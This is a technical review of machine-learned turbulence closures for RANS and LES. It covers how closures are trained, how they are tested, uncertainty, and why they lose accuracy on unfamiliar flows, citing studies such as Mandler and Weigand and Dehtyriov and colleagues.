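# Physical Constraints and Uncertainty Estimates for Machine-Learned Turbulence Models

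## What a turbulence closure is and how one is learned from data

Turbulence is the irregular, eddying motion of air, water and other fluids at high speed or large scale. The Navier–Stokes equations describe it completely, but for most engineering flows no computer can follow every eddy. Engineers instead solve equations for the average flow, or for only the larger eddies, and use a turbulence closure to model the effect of the remaining motion. Most closures in everyday use are decades old and rely on a few constants fitted to simple flows. More recently, researchers have used machine learning to fit closures to detailed simulations. Duraisamy (2020), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning-augmented Reynolds-averaged and Large Eddy Simulation Models of Turbulence*, dates the first wave of this work to 2013. Learned closures often outperform standard ones on flows that resemble the training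 data but can do worse on other flows, so much current work concerns physical constraints on the learned part and estimates of its uncertainty.

### Where the unknown stress comes from

For a fluid of constant density $\rho$ and kinematic viscosity $\nu$, with velocity components $u_i$ and pressure $p$, the Navier–Stokes equations read

$$\frac{\partial u_i}{\partial x_i}=0,\qquad \frac{\partial u_i}{\partial t}+\frac{\partial (u_iu_j)}{\partial x_j}=\nu\nabla^2u_i-\frac1\rho\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_i}.$$

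A repeated index means a sum over the three directions, and $\nabla^2$ adds up the second derivatives in all three. The first equation conserves mass, and the second, which stands for one equation in each direction, conserves momentum. These four equations have four unknowns, so no further equations are needed, but solving them directly takes a lot of computation. Direct numerical simulation (DNS) resolves all the eddies, and the number of grid points it needs grows as $Re^{9/4}$, according to *Data-driven turbulence modeling* (Cinnella, 2024), where the Reynolds number $Re$ measures inertia relative to viscous friction. A tenfold rise in $Re$ therefore requires roughly 180 times as many points.

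Most design work only needs the mean flow. Split each velocity into a mean and a fluctuation, $u_i=U_i+u_i'$, and average the equations. Every linear term simply turns into its own mean. The product does not, because $\overline{u_iu_j}=U_iU_j+\overline{u_i'u_j'}$. The result is the Reynolds-averaged Navier–Stokes (RANS) equations:

$$\frac{\partial U_i}{\partial x_i}=0,\qquad \frac{\partial U_i}{\partial t}+\frac{\partial}{\partial x_j}\left(U_iU_j+\tau_{ij}\right)=\nu\nabla^2U_i-\frac1\rho\frac{\partial P}{\partial x_i},\qquad \tau_{ij}=\overline{u_i'u_j'}.$$

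The new term $\tau_{ij}$ is the Reynolds stress, the mean transport of momentum by the fluctuations. (Some authors define it with a minus sign.) It is symmetric, so it has six independent components, and the four equations now contain ten unknowns. Further exact equations can be derived for $\tau_{ij}$, but they contain new unknown averages, including a correlation between pressure and strain fluctuations, so a model is needed at some point. *Deep Learning-based Algebraic Reynolds Stress Closures for RANS Simulations of Turbulent Flows* (Dehtyriov, MacArt and Sirignano, 2026) estimates that, for typical engineering systems, solving the modeled equations takes about ten orders of magnitude less computation than DNS.

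Large-eddy simulation (LES) replaces the average by a filter, a local smoothing over a chosen width. If a tilde marks filtered quantities and the width is the same everywhere, the filtered momentum equation has the same form, with a subgrid stress in place of the Reynolds stress:

$$\tau^{\mathrm{sgs}}_{ij}=\widetilde{u_iu_j}-\tilde u_i\tilde u_j .$$

Again there are six extra unknowns and no extra equations. The LES solution still varies in time and contains the large eddies, so less is left to model. But infinitely many fine-scale flows share the same filtered field, and each would evolve differently, so, as Duraisamy points out, a closure can reproduce their effect only on average. Near walls even the energetic eddies are tiny, so Xiao and Cinnella (2018), in *Quantification of Model Uncertainty in RANS Simulations*, consider LES too computationally demanding to be practical for wall-bounded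 flows at high Reynolds number and expect RANS to remain the main method in engineering for decades.

### Linear eddy-viscosity models

A few definitions recur in everything that follows. The turbulent kinetic energy is half the sum of the mean squared fluctuations, $k=\tfrac12\overline{u_i'u_i'}$. The anisotropy tensor describes how far the stress departs from being equal in all directions:

$$b_{ij}=\frac{\tau_{ij}}{2k}-\frac{1}{3}\delta_{ij},$$

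where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 for equal indices and 0 otherwise. The mean velocity gradient, $G_{ij}=\partial U_i/\partial x_j$, splits into a strain rate and a rotation rate,

$$S_{ij}=\tfrac12\,(G_{ij}+G_{ji}),\qquad \Omega_{ij}=\tfrac12\,(G_{ij}-G_{ji}).$$

Linear eddy-viscosity models assume that turbulence acts like an additional viscosity $\nu_t$, so that the anisotropy is proportional to the strain rate:

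$$b_{ij}=-\frac{\nu_t}{k}S_{ij}.$$

This assumption, which carries the name of Boussinesq, leaves a single scalar field to find in place of the six stress components.

The usual baseline is the k–omega shear stress transport (SST) model, which Florian Menter published in 1994 and revised with colleagues in 2003. It solves one transport equation for $k$ and another for $\omega$, the specific dissipation rate, whose inverse gives a time scale for the turbulence. Near walls it follows the older k–omega model and further out the k–epsilon model, so that each works where it performs best, as *Transition Prediction for Scramjet Intakes* (2014) explains. The eddy viscosity is

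$$\nu_t=\frac{a_1k}{\max(a_1\omega,\;|S|F_2)},\qquad a_1=0.31,\qquad |S|=\sqrt{2S_{ij}S_{ij}},$$

where $F_2$ is close to 1 inside boundary layers and falls to 0 away from walls. Usually this gives $\nu_t=k/\omega$. In a strongly sheared boundary layer the second term in the denominator takes over and caps the shear stress at $0.31k$. Menter's cap improves the prediction of separation, the point where a flow leaves the surface it was following, but it does not settle the matter. *Improved pressure-gradient sensor for the prediction of separation onset in RANS models* (2024) describes the 2003 version as still state of the art for many industrial uses and yet unable to predict separation reliably on smooth bodies.

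Flow separation is the best-known case where RANS models fail. Behind the separation point, a layer of strong shear forms between the slow recirculating fluid and the main stream. *Data-driven Turbulence Modeling for Separated Flows Considering Non-Local Effect* (2025) reports that RANS models tend to underestimate the eddy viscosity in that layer. The models then predict too little mixing, so the predicted flow rejoins the wall too far downstream.

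The linear relation cannot produce the sideways flow seen in a square duct. Suppose the flow runs straight along the duct, in the $x$ direction. Then only $S_{xy}$ and $S_{xz}$ are nonzero, and the relation makes the two normal stresses in the cross-section equal, $\tau_{yy}=\tau_{zz}=\tfrac23k$, with $\tau_{yz}=0$. These stresses act exactly like an extra pressure and cannot set the fluid moving sideways. In real turbulence the normal stresses are unequal near the corners, and the difference drives eight weak vortices. A linear model predicts none of them for any value of $\nu_t$, so learning only $\nu_t$ from data cannot fix the error.

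The linear relation is also less accurate in flows with strong streamline curvature, partly because it contains $S_{ij}$ but not $\Omega_{ij}$. Nonlinear models and full Reynolds-stress transport models address some of these defects, but their use is limited, which Xiao and Cinnella attribute to a lack of robustness.

### Learning the closure

A learned closure puts a regression somewhere in this structure. The regression may be a neural network, a random forest or an algebraic formula found by a search program. Its inputs are usually dimensionless local flow quantities, such as strain and rotation rates multiplied by a turbulent time scale. Methods differ mainly in what the regression predicts and how much the flow solver is involved in training.

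The most direct way is to predict the stress. One takes a DNS, computes the inputs $q$ and the anisotropy $b$ at every point, and adjusts the weights $w$ of the regression to minimise

$$\sum_n \left\lVert b^{\mathrm{ref}}(x_n)-b_w\!\left(q^{\mathrm{ref}}(x_n)\right)\right\rVert^2 .$$

The predicted anisotropy then goes into the momentum equation. The standard example is the tensor-basis neural network, which Julia Ling and colleagues introduced in 2016. It builds $b$ from products of $S$ and $\Omega$ so that the result does not depend on the choice of axes. In *Realizability-Informed Machine Learning for Turbulence Anisotropy Mappings* (2024), predictions of this type brought the recirculation zone behind a hill close to the DNS result. Training takes little compute and needs no solver. The weakness, according to Duraisamy, is that the inputs come from DNS during training but from the RANS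 model when the network is used. Even if the RANS model's strain rate is right, its $k$ and dissipation can be far from the true values, because modelers tuned them to give a good mean flow.

Frozen inversion deals with part of this mismatch by learning a correction to a specific baseline model. Schmelzer, Dwight and Cinnella (2019), in *Discovery of Algebraic Reynolds-Stress Models Using Sparse Symbolic Regression*, add two unknown fields to the SST model, an anisotropy correction $b^\Delta_{ij}$ and an energy source $R$:

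$$b_{ij}=-\frac{\nu_t}{k}S_{ij}+b^{\Delta}_{ij},\qquad U_j\frac{\partial k}{\partial x_j}=P_k+R-\beta^*\omega k+\frac{\partial}{\partial x_j}\left[(\nu+\sigma_k\nu_t)\frac{\partial k}{\partial x_j}\right].$$

Here $P_k=-2k\,b_{ij}\,\partial U_i/\partial x_j$ is the rate at which the mean flow transfers energy to the turbulence, and $\beta^*$ and $\sigma_k$ are SST constants. They hold $U$, $k$ and $\tau$ at their reference values and solve only the $\omega$ equation, which gives the eddy viscosity the SST model would have if its mean flow were right. Subtracting the linear stress from the true one leaves $b^\Delta$, and $R$ is the remaining imbalance in the $k$ equation. They feed $R$ back into the $\omega$ equation and repeat until the solution stops changing. They then fit both fields by regression as functions of local inputs. When the fitted model is used, $b^\Delta$ enters the momentum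 equation and the energy production, and $R$ enters the $k$ and $\omega$ equations.

Schmelzer and colleagues also measured how much error each stage introduces. With the two correction fields inserted as fixed maps, the mean squared velocity error fell to 0.17% of the SST model's over periodic hills, 2.3% in a converging–diverging channel and 23% over a curved step. With algebraic formulas in place of the maps, the best results were about 22%, 21% and 30%. Nearly all the remaining error on the hills therefore comes from approximating the maps with functions of local inputs, while most of the error on the step was already present with the fixed maps.

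Mandler and Weigand (2024), in *Generalization Limits of Data-Driven Turbulence Models*, give an example of such a regression. Their networks have six hidden layers of six neurons each. The five inputs are the dimensionless strain and rotation magnitudes, a ratio of turbulent length scales, a Reynolds number based on wall distance, and one of the SST model's own blending arguments. The outputs are two coefficients, one that sets the eddy viscosity and one that scales the energy correction. The solver keeps the ordinary SST viscosity term and adds the difference between the learned and original stress as a source term, which they found helped stability. Buchanan, Eidi and Dwight (2026), in *Bayesian neural network correction of RANS turbulence models*, use the same inversion but apply the corrections only where a classifier detects a separated shear layer.

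Frozen inversion needs the full reference field of velocity and stress, which rarely exists for practical flows. Field inversion can use sparse measurements, such as friction along a wall or even an overall performance figure. It places an unknown multiplier $\beta(x)$ on a term of the model, for instance the production of $k$, and searches for the field that brings the solver's output closest to the measurements. Since $\beta$ has an unknown value in every grid cell, the search relies on adjoint equations, which give the gradient with respect to all of these values at once. A regression then learns to predict $\beta$ from inputs that the corrected RANS model produced. The recovered field need not be physically right. Duraisamy shows a channel flow in which a correction inferred from mean velocity reproduces velocity and shear stress accurately but gives the wrong anisotropy.

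The last option is to do the regression inside the solver during training. The solver computes a complete converged flow for each trial set of weights, and the training error compares that flow with the data. The model's inputs therefore come from the same solver in training and in use. This is computationally demanding. Dehtyriov and colleagues report that ordinary automatic differentiation through the solver's roughly ten thousand iterations ran out of 128 GB of memory on grids of 64 by 64 cells, so they had to derive special adjoint equations. Other researchers avoid gradients by evolving formulas and running a simulation for each candidate. *Realizability-Constrained Machine Learning for Turbulence Closures in Wake Flows* (2026) reports that this involves thousands of candidates and that a considerable share of the computing time is spent on runs that never yield a usable model.

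Dehtyriov and colleagues compared several of these training methods on the same square-duct data. In their own closure, a network adjusts seven coefficients of an explicit algebraic Reynolds stress model (EARSM), an older nonlinear closure that they also used as the baseline. They trained on two Reynolds numbers and tested on four others.

| Closure | Error on training flows (×10⁻³) | Error on test flows (×10⁻³) |
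|---|---|---|
| Baseline EARSM, nothing learned | 7.53 | 7.38 |
| Tensor-basis network, trained on DNS stresses | 584 | 609 |
| Coefficient network, trained on DNS data | solver diverged | solver diverged |
| Field inversion, then regression | 28.1 | 17.4 |
| Learned force in the momentum equation, trained through the solver | 4.14 | 5.17 |
| Coefficient network, trained through the solver | 2.45 | 3.56 |

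The third and last rows are the most informative pair because they share one network design and differ only in training. In field inversion, the inversion step alone reached 3.96 on the training flows, but the regression that followed undid the gain. These results call for some caution because the group itself ran the competing methods against its own, on two-dimensional grids, and did not include frozen inversion. Still, tuning alone seems unlikely to close gaps of this size.

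The same choices exist for LES, where the inputs are resolved velocity gradients and the filter width, and the output is the subgrid stress or the force it exerts. The smallest resolved eddies carry numerical error, so the right stress depends on the code as well as the physics. Beck and Kurz (2020), in *A Perspective on Machine Learning Methods in Turbulence Modelling*, therefore treat consistency between training data, model and discretisation as a key issue.

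### Two ways to test a closure

An a priori test evaluates the closure without running the solver. For flow over a hill, for example, the closure receives the mean velocity gradients from a DNS at each grid point, and the test compares the predicted shear component $b_{12}$ with the DNS value. An a posteriori test runs the solver with the closure in place until it converges, then compares the resulting flow with the DNS, for example at the point where it reattaches to the floor behind the hill.

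A priori tests are quick and useful for finding errors in the regression, but they are a poor guide to a posteriori performance. Duraisamy calls a good a priori result neither necessary nor sufficient. The Smagorinsky model, a simple eddy-viscosity closure for LES, does poorly a priori but works in practice, while inserting Reynolds stresses directly from a reputable DNS can still produce an unsatisfactory velocity field. Small stress errors can also grow or destabilise the solver. Even in a converged solution, the velocity can improve while the stress gets worse, as happened when Schmelzer and colleagues switched on the correction $R$ for the periodic hills. An engineer who wants to predict drag or heat load should therefore give most weight to a posteriori results.

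### Two kinds of uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge or data. For example, a closure trained only on flow over hills makes uncertain predictions where a jet strikes a plate, because its training data include no similar flow. Adding DNS data for the jet would reduce that uncertainty.

Aleatoric uncertainty is scatter in the target at fixed inputs. For example, a point just behind a hill crest and one far downstream can have the same dimensionless strain and rotation rates but different anisotropy, because the turbulence reached them by different paths. A closure that receives only these local rates must predict the same anisotropy at both points, and more DNS data of the same kind will map the scatter more precisely without reducing it. Buchanan and colleagues use the term in this sense and stress that it does not mean measurement noise. Adding an input that carries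 the history of the flow could reduce the scatter, so what counts as aleatoric depends on the choice of inputs. Cinnella instead reserves "aleatory" for real variability, such as manufacturing tolerances or inflow conditions, and counts every defect of the turbulence model as epistemic. Two papers can therefore divide the same closure's uncertainty differently without disagreeing about the physics.

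### The standard test flows

Researchers use a small set of flows again and again, mostly because good reference data exist for them.

The simplest is the plane channel, a flow between two parallel walls whose mean properties change only with distance from the wall. Standard models already predict it well, so it mainly tests whether a learned correction makes their predictions worse. The square duct adds corners and their eight vortices. The sideways motion is only about 1% of the main flow, so a closure can have a low overall velocity error and still miss it. Dehtyriov and colleagues use DNS at Reynolds numbers from 4,410 to 40,000, based on the bulk velocity.

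Flow over periodic hills is the most common training case. Identical hills line the floor of a channel, and the flow separates just behind each crest, reattaches on the floor and accelerates up the next slope. The usual reference data are an LES at a Reynolds number of 10,595 and the simulations in *Flows Over Periodic Hills of Parameterized Geometries* (2019), which vary the hill shape at a Reynolds number of 5,600. A width factor $\alpha$ sets the slope. In the set-up of Buchanan and colleagues, the steepest part of the wall slopes at 59.8° for $\alpha=0.5$, 40.7° for $\alpha=1$ and 29.8° for $\alpha=1.5$. Papers base the Reynolds number on different lengths, so the values are not always comparable. Mandler and Weigand quote 22,803 for their training flow, based on the hydraulic diameter of the channel, while others list the same flow at 5,600, based on hill height.

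The curved backward-facing step has a single rounded drop in the floor with a separation bubble behind it, and its Reynolds number is 13,700. The NASA wall-mounted hump is a smooth bump on a flat wall, and the flow separates on its lee side. Its Reynolds number, based on the hump's length, is 936,000, which is far closer to aircraft conditions than the hills are. In the impinging jet, a stream hits a plate head-on and spreads along it. Near the impact point, the fluid is squeezed and stretched more than sheared, and the streamlines bend sharply, so the flow has little in common with separation behind a hill.

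Until recently, each group chose its own test cases from these flows and its own error measure. McConkey, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *The Closure Challenge*, set up a common benchmark with four hill shapes, three ducts and the NASA hump, none of which entrants may use for training. The score is the average velocity error as a fraction of the mean speed. In March 2026 the best of three entries scored 0.0595, or about 6%. The benchmark includes neither a plane channel nor an impinging jet, so a model that scores well may still make predictions worse on the kinds of flow that differ most from the usual training data.

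## Why learned closures lose accuracy on unfamiliar flows

A learned closure usually keeps its advantage over a standard one when the Reynolds number or the shape of an obstacle changes, but often loses it when the type of flow changes. *On the generalizability of machine-learning-assisted anisotropy mappings for predictive turbulence modelling* (2022) reports this pattern for several kinds of regression and three types of flow. In the NASA presentation *Introduction to the Collaborative Testing Challenge* (2022), Rumsey likewise says that data-driven improvements typically apply only to cases very similar to the training cases. Published results can make learned closures look more general than they are because, according to *Uncertainty and Error Quantification for Data-Driven Reynolds-Averaged Turbulence Modelling* (2025), researchers usually test on flows that share features with the training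 flows.

Learned closures lose accuracy on unfamiliar flows for at least three reasons. The closure's inputs may lie far from any training data. Two flows may have similar inputs but require different outputs. The learned correction may also undo some of a standard model's calibration, such as the tuning that gives the correct velocity profile near a flat wall. More data can help with the first problem, but the other two need different remedies.

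### One hill-trained closure on nine flows

Mandler and Weigand trained their closure, a linear eddy-viscosity model with two learned coefficients, on DNS of a single periodic-hill flow with $\alpha=1$. They left out points with weak strain, where the linear relation fits badly and the networks would have learned unstable trends. They also limited how steeply the outputs could change with the inputs. They then ran the closure in the solver on nine flows: the training flow, four variations on it, a channel with square ribs, a plane channel, an impinging jet and a ribbed cooling channel like those inside turbine blades.

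They measure error as the mean absolute error along a wall divided by the mean reference value. The SST errors below are calculated from the other two columns.

| Flow | Quantity | SST error | Learned closure's error | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill, training flow | skin friction | 89% | 83% | −7% |
| Steeper hill ($\alpha=0.5$) | skin friction | 45% | 56% | +24% |
| Gentler hill ($\alpha=1.5$) | skin friction | 68% | 50% | −27% |
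| Ribs | skin friction, estimated from velocity near the wall | 100% | 58% | −42% |
| Ribs | heat transfer | 38% | 17% | −55% |
| Plane channel | skin friction | 0.7% | 3% | +321% |
| Plane channel | heat transfer | 5% | 10% | +116% |
| Impinging jet | heat transfer | 7% | 25% | +274% |
| Two-pass cooling channel | heat transfer | 11% | 18% | +60% |

The learned closure transferred well to most separated flows. Between the ribs, SST predicted no reattachment, while the learned closure followed the measured trend but slightly overestimated the recirculation zone. It also predicted velocity more accurately than SST at Reynolds numbers from 2,850 to 150,664, although the improvement was smaller at the high end of this range.

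The steeper hill is a partial exception because the learned closure's error was lower there than on its training flow, but SST's error fell by more between the two flows. Dehtyriov and colleagues found something similar with a different closure and baseline. At $\alpha=0.5$, their hill-trained closure had 1.8 times the baseline's velocity error, although it did far better than the baseline on the three other unseen hills. In both studies, the baseline was most accurate on the steep hill.

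The error in the plane channel rose by 321%, but it was very small to begin with, and an error of 3% would be acceptable in many designs. The jet is more worrying because the learned closure predicted far too much heat transfer at the point of impact and missed a second peak further out, even though both closures predicted velocities within the experimental uncertainty. Both used the same simple model for turbulent heat transport, so the difference in heat transfer comes from the eddy viscosity.

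The cooling channel combines all these situations. Coolant flows through a ribbed passage, turns through a bend and returns through a second ribbed passage. Behind the first few ribs, where the flow resembles the training case, the learned closure agreed very well with the measurements. It overestimated heat transfer in the bend and on the narrow side walls, where slanted ribs drive the fluid against the wall much like a jet. The overall error rose by about 60% despite the improvement behind the first ribs.

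To check whether the poor result was specific to one version of the closure, Mandler and Weigand retrained it with different combinations of channel, duct and hill data, different regression methods and different inputs. They also added nonlinear terms to the stress relation. Some versions failed to converge. Others came close to SST on the cooling channel, but none gave a net gain. Improving on SST was hard in this test because it already lay within the 8% experimental uncertainty on most of the channel's wall segments. They calculated that even a model that always fell within the uncertainty band could have reduced the error by only about 30%.

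### Inputs far from the training data

A DNS supplies values at millions of grid points, but many of those points have nearly the same inputs. Charles Hirsch gave an example at a NASA symposium in July 2022, using the ratio

$$r=\frac{\Omega^2}{S^2+\Omega^2},$$

which is 0 where fluid stretches without rotating, 0.5 in simple shear and 1 in pure rotation. Hirsch's European project, HiFi-TURB, was building a large database of simulations for training closures. As Rumsey and Coleman (2022), in *NASA Symposium on Turbulence Modeling*, report, $r$ was very close to 0.5 in most of the flows the project had computed. A closure trained on such data has little to go on at the impact point of a jet, where $r$ approaches 0, or in the core of a vortex, where it approaches 1.

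A closure can also receive unfamiliar inputs in a familiar flow. In square-duct tests by Dehtyriov and colleagues, all five inputs of the tensor-basis network differed between the DNS and the RANS solution, and the median error in the predicted anisotropy was about 50% even at a Reynolds number from the training set.

There are several ways to measure how unfamiliar an input is, and they can disagree. Write $q$ for the vector of inputs at one point, scaled so that each input has a similar range, and $q_j$ for the training points. The most direct measure is the distance to the nearest neighbor in the training set,

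$$\delta(q)=\frac{\min_j\lVert q-q_j\rVert}{d^*},$$

where Mandler and Weigand take $d^*$ to be the average distance between training points. Training-set support is the inverse, $1/\delta$. They regard a point as well supported if $\delta<1$.

This calculation requires access to the whole training set. The Mahalanobis distance needs only the mean $\mu$ of the training inputs and their covariance matrix $V$:

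$$D_M(q)=\sqrt{(q-\mu)^{\mathsf T}V^{-1}(q-\mu)}.$$

It measures distance from the center of the training data and counts a step as longer in directions where the data vary little.

Extrapolation has a narrower meaning. A closure interpolates at $q$ if $q$ is a weighted average of training points,

$$q=\sum_j w_jq_j,\qquad w_j\ge 0,\qquad \sum_j w_j=1,$$

and extrapolates otherwise. The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the data. If the training points form two separate clusters, a point halfway between them lies inside the hull even though no training point is near. A point just outside one cluster requires extrapolation even though it has a close neighbor.

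The idea of using distance as a warning is about a decade old. In 2015 Julia Ling and Jeremy Templeton defined the distance from a query to its nearest training point and proposed the Mahalanobis version to save memory. In 2017 Wu and colleagues gave that version a probabilistic interpretation, which holds if the training inputs are normally distributed, but they usually aren't. The reasoning behind both is plausible, since a regression has no good basis for its answer without nearby data. Nishi, Krumbein and colleagues (2024), in *On the Generalization Capability of a Data-Driven Turbulence Model*, still used the Mahalanobis distance this way to look for the cause of a failed prediction.

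Mandler and Weigand tested the idea on their training flow. They ranked the points of the converged solution by support and by the accuracy of the velocity there. The correlation between the two rankings was about 14%, where 100% would mean identical rankings and 0% no relation. The Mahalanobis version also greatly underestimated the support in the shear layer behind the hill crest. They conclude that support can indicate how much confidence a prediction deserves but does not reliably indicate its error.

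The 14% figure is weaker evidence than it may seem. The velocity predictions were accurate almost everywhere on this flow, so there was little error for a distance measure to detect. The poorly supported regions also had weak strain, where an eddy-viscosity model produces little stress and a wrong coefficient has little effect. And because the velocity at one point depends on stresses elsewhere, even a perfect indicator of stress error need not match the velocity error.

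The comparison between flows is more convincing. The average $\delta$ in the cooling channel, where the closure did clearly worse than SST, was 0.35, the same as on the training flow. It was highest, at 0.56, for the hill at the lowest Reynolds number, where the predicted velocity matched the reference almost exactly. The jet's value of 0.41 was higher than those of other flows at similar Reynolds numbers, and the jet had poor support in all the regions of interest. Distance was therefore a sensible warning sign for the jet, but it gave no warning for the cooling channel and a false one for the hill at the lowest Reynolds number.

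### Similar inputs that require different outputs

Suppose that a closure receives only the dimensionless strain and rotation rates and has to predict the shear anisotropy $b_{12}$. At one point in flow A and one point in flow B these inputs are identical, but the true value is −0.10 in A and −0.20 in B. (The numbers are invented for illustration.) The closure must give one answer $m$ for both, and least squares chooses the value that minimises

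$$L(m)=(m+0.10)^2+(m+0.20)^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $4m+0.60=0$, so $m=-0.15$, the mean of the two targets. The predicted stress is 50% too strong in A and 25% too weak in B. Using a bigger network or a million such points from each flow doesn't change the minimum. If three quarters of the points come from A, $m$ becomes −0.125, which reduces the error in A and increases it in B. If all of them come from A, the closure is exact there but predicts only half the stress in B. The nearest-neighbor distance doesn't detect this error, because it is zero at the point in B whenever the training set contains the point in A.

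The same inputs can then correspond to different outputs. Mandler and Weigand consider this the most likely cause of their generalization errors, and it would explain why the closure lost accuracy where support was good. However, they argue largely by elimination. They show that poor support does not account for the errors, but they do not list pairs of points with matching inputs and conflicting targets. They suggest finding such pairs by measuring distance in inputs and outputs together.

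The work of Nishi and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, contains what looks like a clear case. They took a correction that an earlier project had trained on three airfoils and applied it to the NASA wall-mounted hump. It multiplies the production term of the Spalart–Allmaras model, a one-equation eddy-viscosity closure common in aeronautics, by

$$\beta=1-0.7059\,\exp\!\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{3}\frac{(\eta_i-\eta_{0,i})^2}{a_i}\right),$$

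where the $\eta_i$ are three local inputs and the $\eta_{0,i}$ and $a_i$ are fitted constants. On the hump, the baseline already predicted reattachment too far downstream, and the corrected model moved it further still. Nishi and colleagues mainly blame extrapolation, since the Mahalanobis distance was high in the separated shear layer. They add that a different correction may be necessary even where close training data exist.

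The formula supports the second explanation. Since the exponential lies between 0 and 1, $\beta$ never exceeds 1, so the correction can only reduce turbulence production. That helps on an airfoil at a high angle of attack, where standard models predict too little separation. On the hump, standard models already underestimate the turbulent stress behind the separation point, so the correction has the wrong sign there. Far from the center of the fitted bump, the exponential vanishes and the model returns to its baseline. The added error must therefore come from places where the inputs are close enough to that center to trigger the airfoil correction. A second model in the same comparison did improve the hump prediction. It was trained on the curved backward-facing step, where standard models predict reattachment too late, as they do on the hump.

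Some of these conflicts may be abrupt, because turbulence statistics can bifurcate, meaning that a small change in conditions moves the flow into a different state with a different relation between strain and stress. Rumsey and Coleman record that members of a panel at the NASA symposium concluded that a closure would need training data from every such state, and called this "an extraordinarily tall order". *Turbulence closure modeling with data-driven techniques* (2021) studied the problem with simplified stand-ins for turbulence, since it is easy to generate data for them over the whole range of conditions. It predicts that learned RANS closures will have limited use on real engineering flows until comparable data exist for real turbulence, and adds that such data might improve traditional closures just as much.

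Adding an input can resolve a conflict. In the example above, an input $z$ that equals 0 in flow A and 1 in flow B would allow the exact fit $m=-0.10-0.10z$. Mandler and Weigand doubt that this works in practice for many flows at once. Inputs built from strain and rotation are often strongly correlated, and in plane flows such as the periodic hills only two of them are independent and nonzero. With a fixed amount of data, each added input makes overfitting more likely. A more complex closure also tends to amplify small errors as the solver iterates, because the RANS equations are ill-conditioned.

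*On the generalizability of machine-learning-assisted anisotropy mappings for predictive turbulence modelling* found that training on a more varied set of flows reduced the accuracy gap between familiar and new flows. This is compatible with the example, because more varied data fill in missing regions of the input space, which helps until the remaining errors come from conflicting targets.

### Losing the calibration of the standard model

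Among the simple flows that modelers use to calibrate standard closures, the most important is the boundary layer along a flat wall. Let $u_\tau$ be the friction velocity, the square root of the wall shear stress divided by density. Outside a thin layer next to the wall, the mean velocity follows the law of the wall,

$$\frac{U}{u_\tau}=\frac{1}{\kappa}\ln\!\left(\frac{y\,u_\tau}{\nu}\right)+B,\qquad \kappa\approx0.41,\quad B\approx5,$$

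where $y$ is the distance from the wall. This law is what allows RANS models to predict friction on wings and hulls at Reynolds numbers far beyond any DNS.

The SST model reproduces it because its constants fit together. Near a wall its equation for $\omega$ is

$$U_j\frac{\partial\omega}{\partial x_j}=\gamma\frac{\omega}{k}P_k-\beta_0\omega^2+\frac{\partial}{\partial x_j}\left[(\nu+\sigma_\omega\nu_t)\frac{\partial\omega}{\partial x_j}\right].$$

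In the logarithmic layer, the left side and the viscosity $\nu$ are negligible, and the production of $k$ balances its dissipation. The solution there is

$$\frac{dU}{dy}=\frac{u_\tau}{\kappa y},\qquad k=\frac{u_\tau^2}{\sqrt{\beta^*}},\qquad \omega=\frac{u_\tau}{\sqrt{\beta^*}\,\kappa y}.$$

Substituting these into the $\omega$ equation gives a condition on the constants:

$$\gamma=\frac{\beta_0}{\beta^*}-\frac{\sigma_\omega\kappa^2}{\sqrt{\beta^*}}.$$

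With the model's values $\beta_0=0.075$, $\beta^*=0.09$ and $\sigma_\omega=0.5$, the right side is 0.553 for $\kappa=0.41$, and the model uses $\gamma=0.556$. If a learned correction raises $\gamma$ by 10% in this layer, the same condition gives $\kappa\approx0.365$, and the velocity profile becomes about 12% steeper on a logarithmic scale. The boundary layers in the periodic-hill flow all have pressure gradients, so training on that flow alone would not directly penalise such a change.

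In the plane channel, the closure of Mandler and Weigand preserved the logarithmic layer but deviated in the buffer layer, which lies between the logarithmic layer and the viscous layer at the wall. They attribute this to the retraining, which did not account for the balance that had guided the original calibration. SST also contains Menter's cap on the eddy viscosity, which restrains turbulent transport where the flow decelerates strongly. The learned coefficient replaced the capped expression without any explicit limiter, and Mandler and Weigand attribute the jet's excess heat transfer at the impact point to this omission. They also point out that a standard model may be accurate because its errors cancel. Correcting one error can then expose another.

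Several speakers at the NASA symposium wanted to make this calibration a strict requirement. George Huang called the flat plate and its logarithmic profile "anchor points" that any learned model must preserve. Philippe Spalart, who co-developed the Spalart–Allmaras model, argued that the flat-plate boundary layer should not be sacrificed because it is a clear success of turbulence theory and relevant to many applications. Menter's tunable GEKO model already works this way. Rumsey and Coleman explain that users can adjust the amount of separation or the width of a jet, but every setting gives the same flat-plate boundary layer. Mandler and Weigand expect such constraints to conflict with the coefficients that suit the training flow, and note that it is unclear how to enforce each constraint only where it applies.

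A correction restricted to the regions that need it is less likely to create this conflict. *Data-Driven RANS Closures Using a Relative Importance Term Analysis Based Classifier* (2025) cites work by Rumsey and others showing that the main RANS errors in separated flows lie outside the boundary layer, especially in the shear layers. A correction confined to the shear layer leaves the calibrated wall region unchanged. On the hump, however, the airfoil correction of Nishi and colleagues was active in much of the boundary layer, including the stretch upstream where there was no pressure gradient and nothing to correct.

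### How general a learned closure can be

From their results, Mandler and Weigand conclude that the universality of data-driven eddy-viscosity models with variable coefficients is "inherently limited". They argue that different flows require different coefficients at similar inputs, so a model needs more inputs and a more complex closure to tell those flows apart. The added complexity makes the solver less stable, which limits how many types of flow one model can handle. They do not know what the limit is, and allow that a single closure might cover two or a few types. They expect the limit to apply whether or not training includes the solver.

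The first step depends heavily on what the network predicts. The main study uses a linear eddy-viscosity model, which has only one coefficient for adjusting the direction-dependent effects of turbulence. That coefficient has to compensate for everything the linear relation leaves out, which differs between flows. A closure with a better stress relation might need coefficients that vary less from flow to flow. The retrained versions with nonlinear terms are evidence against this, but Mandler and Weigand tested them only as variants of the same approach and recommend studying nonlinear closures separately.

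Dehtyriov and colleagues provide the strongest evidence of wider transfer. Their network adjusts the coefficients of an algebraic model whose form comes from the exact stress equations, assuming that turbulence adapts quickly to the local strain. They trained the closure only on square ducts, where the flow never separates, and ran it on five periodic hills without retraining. The average velocity error was $1.24\times10^{-3}$, compared with $5.73\times10^{-3}$ for the same model with its standard constants. On the four hill shapes that allow a fair comparison, the duct-trained closure did about as well as a version trained on a hill.

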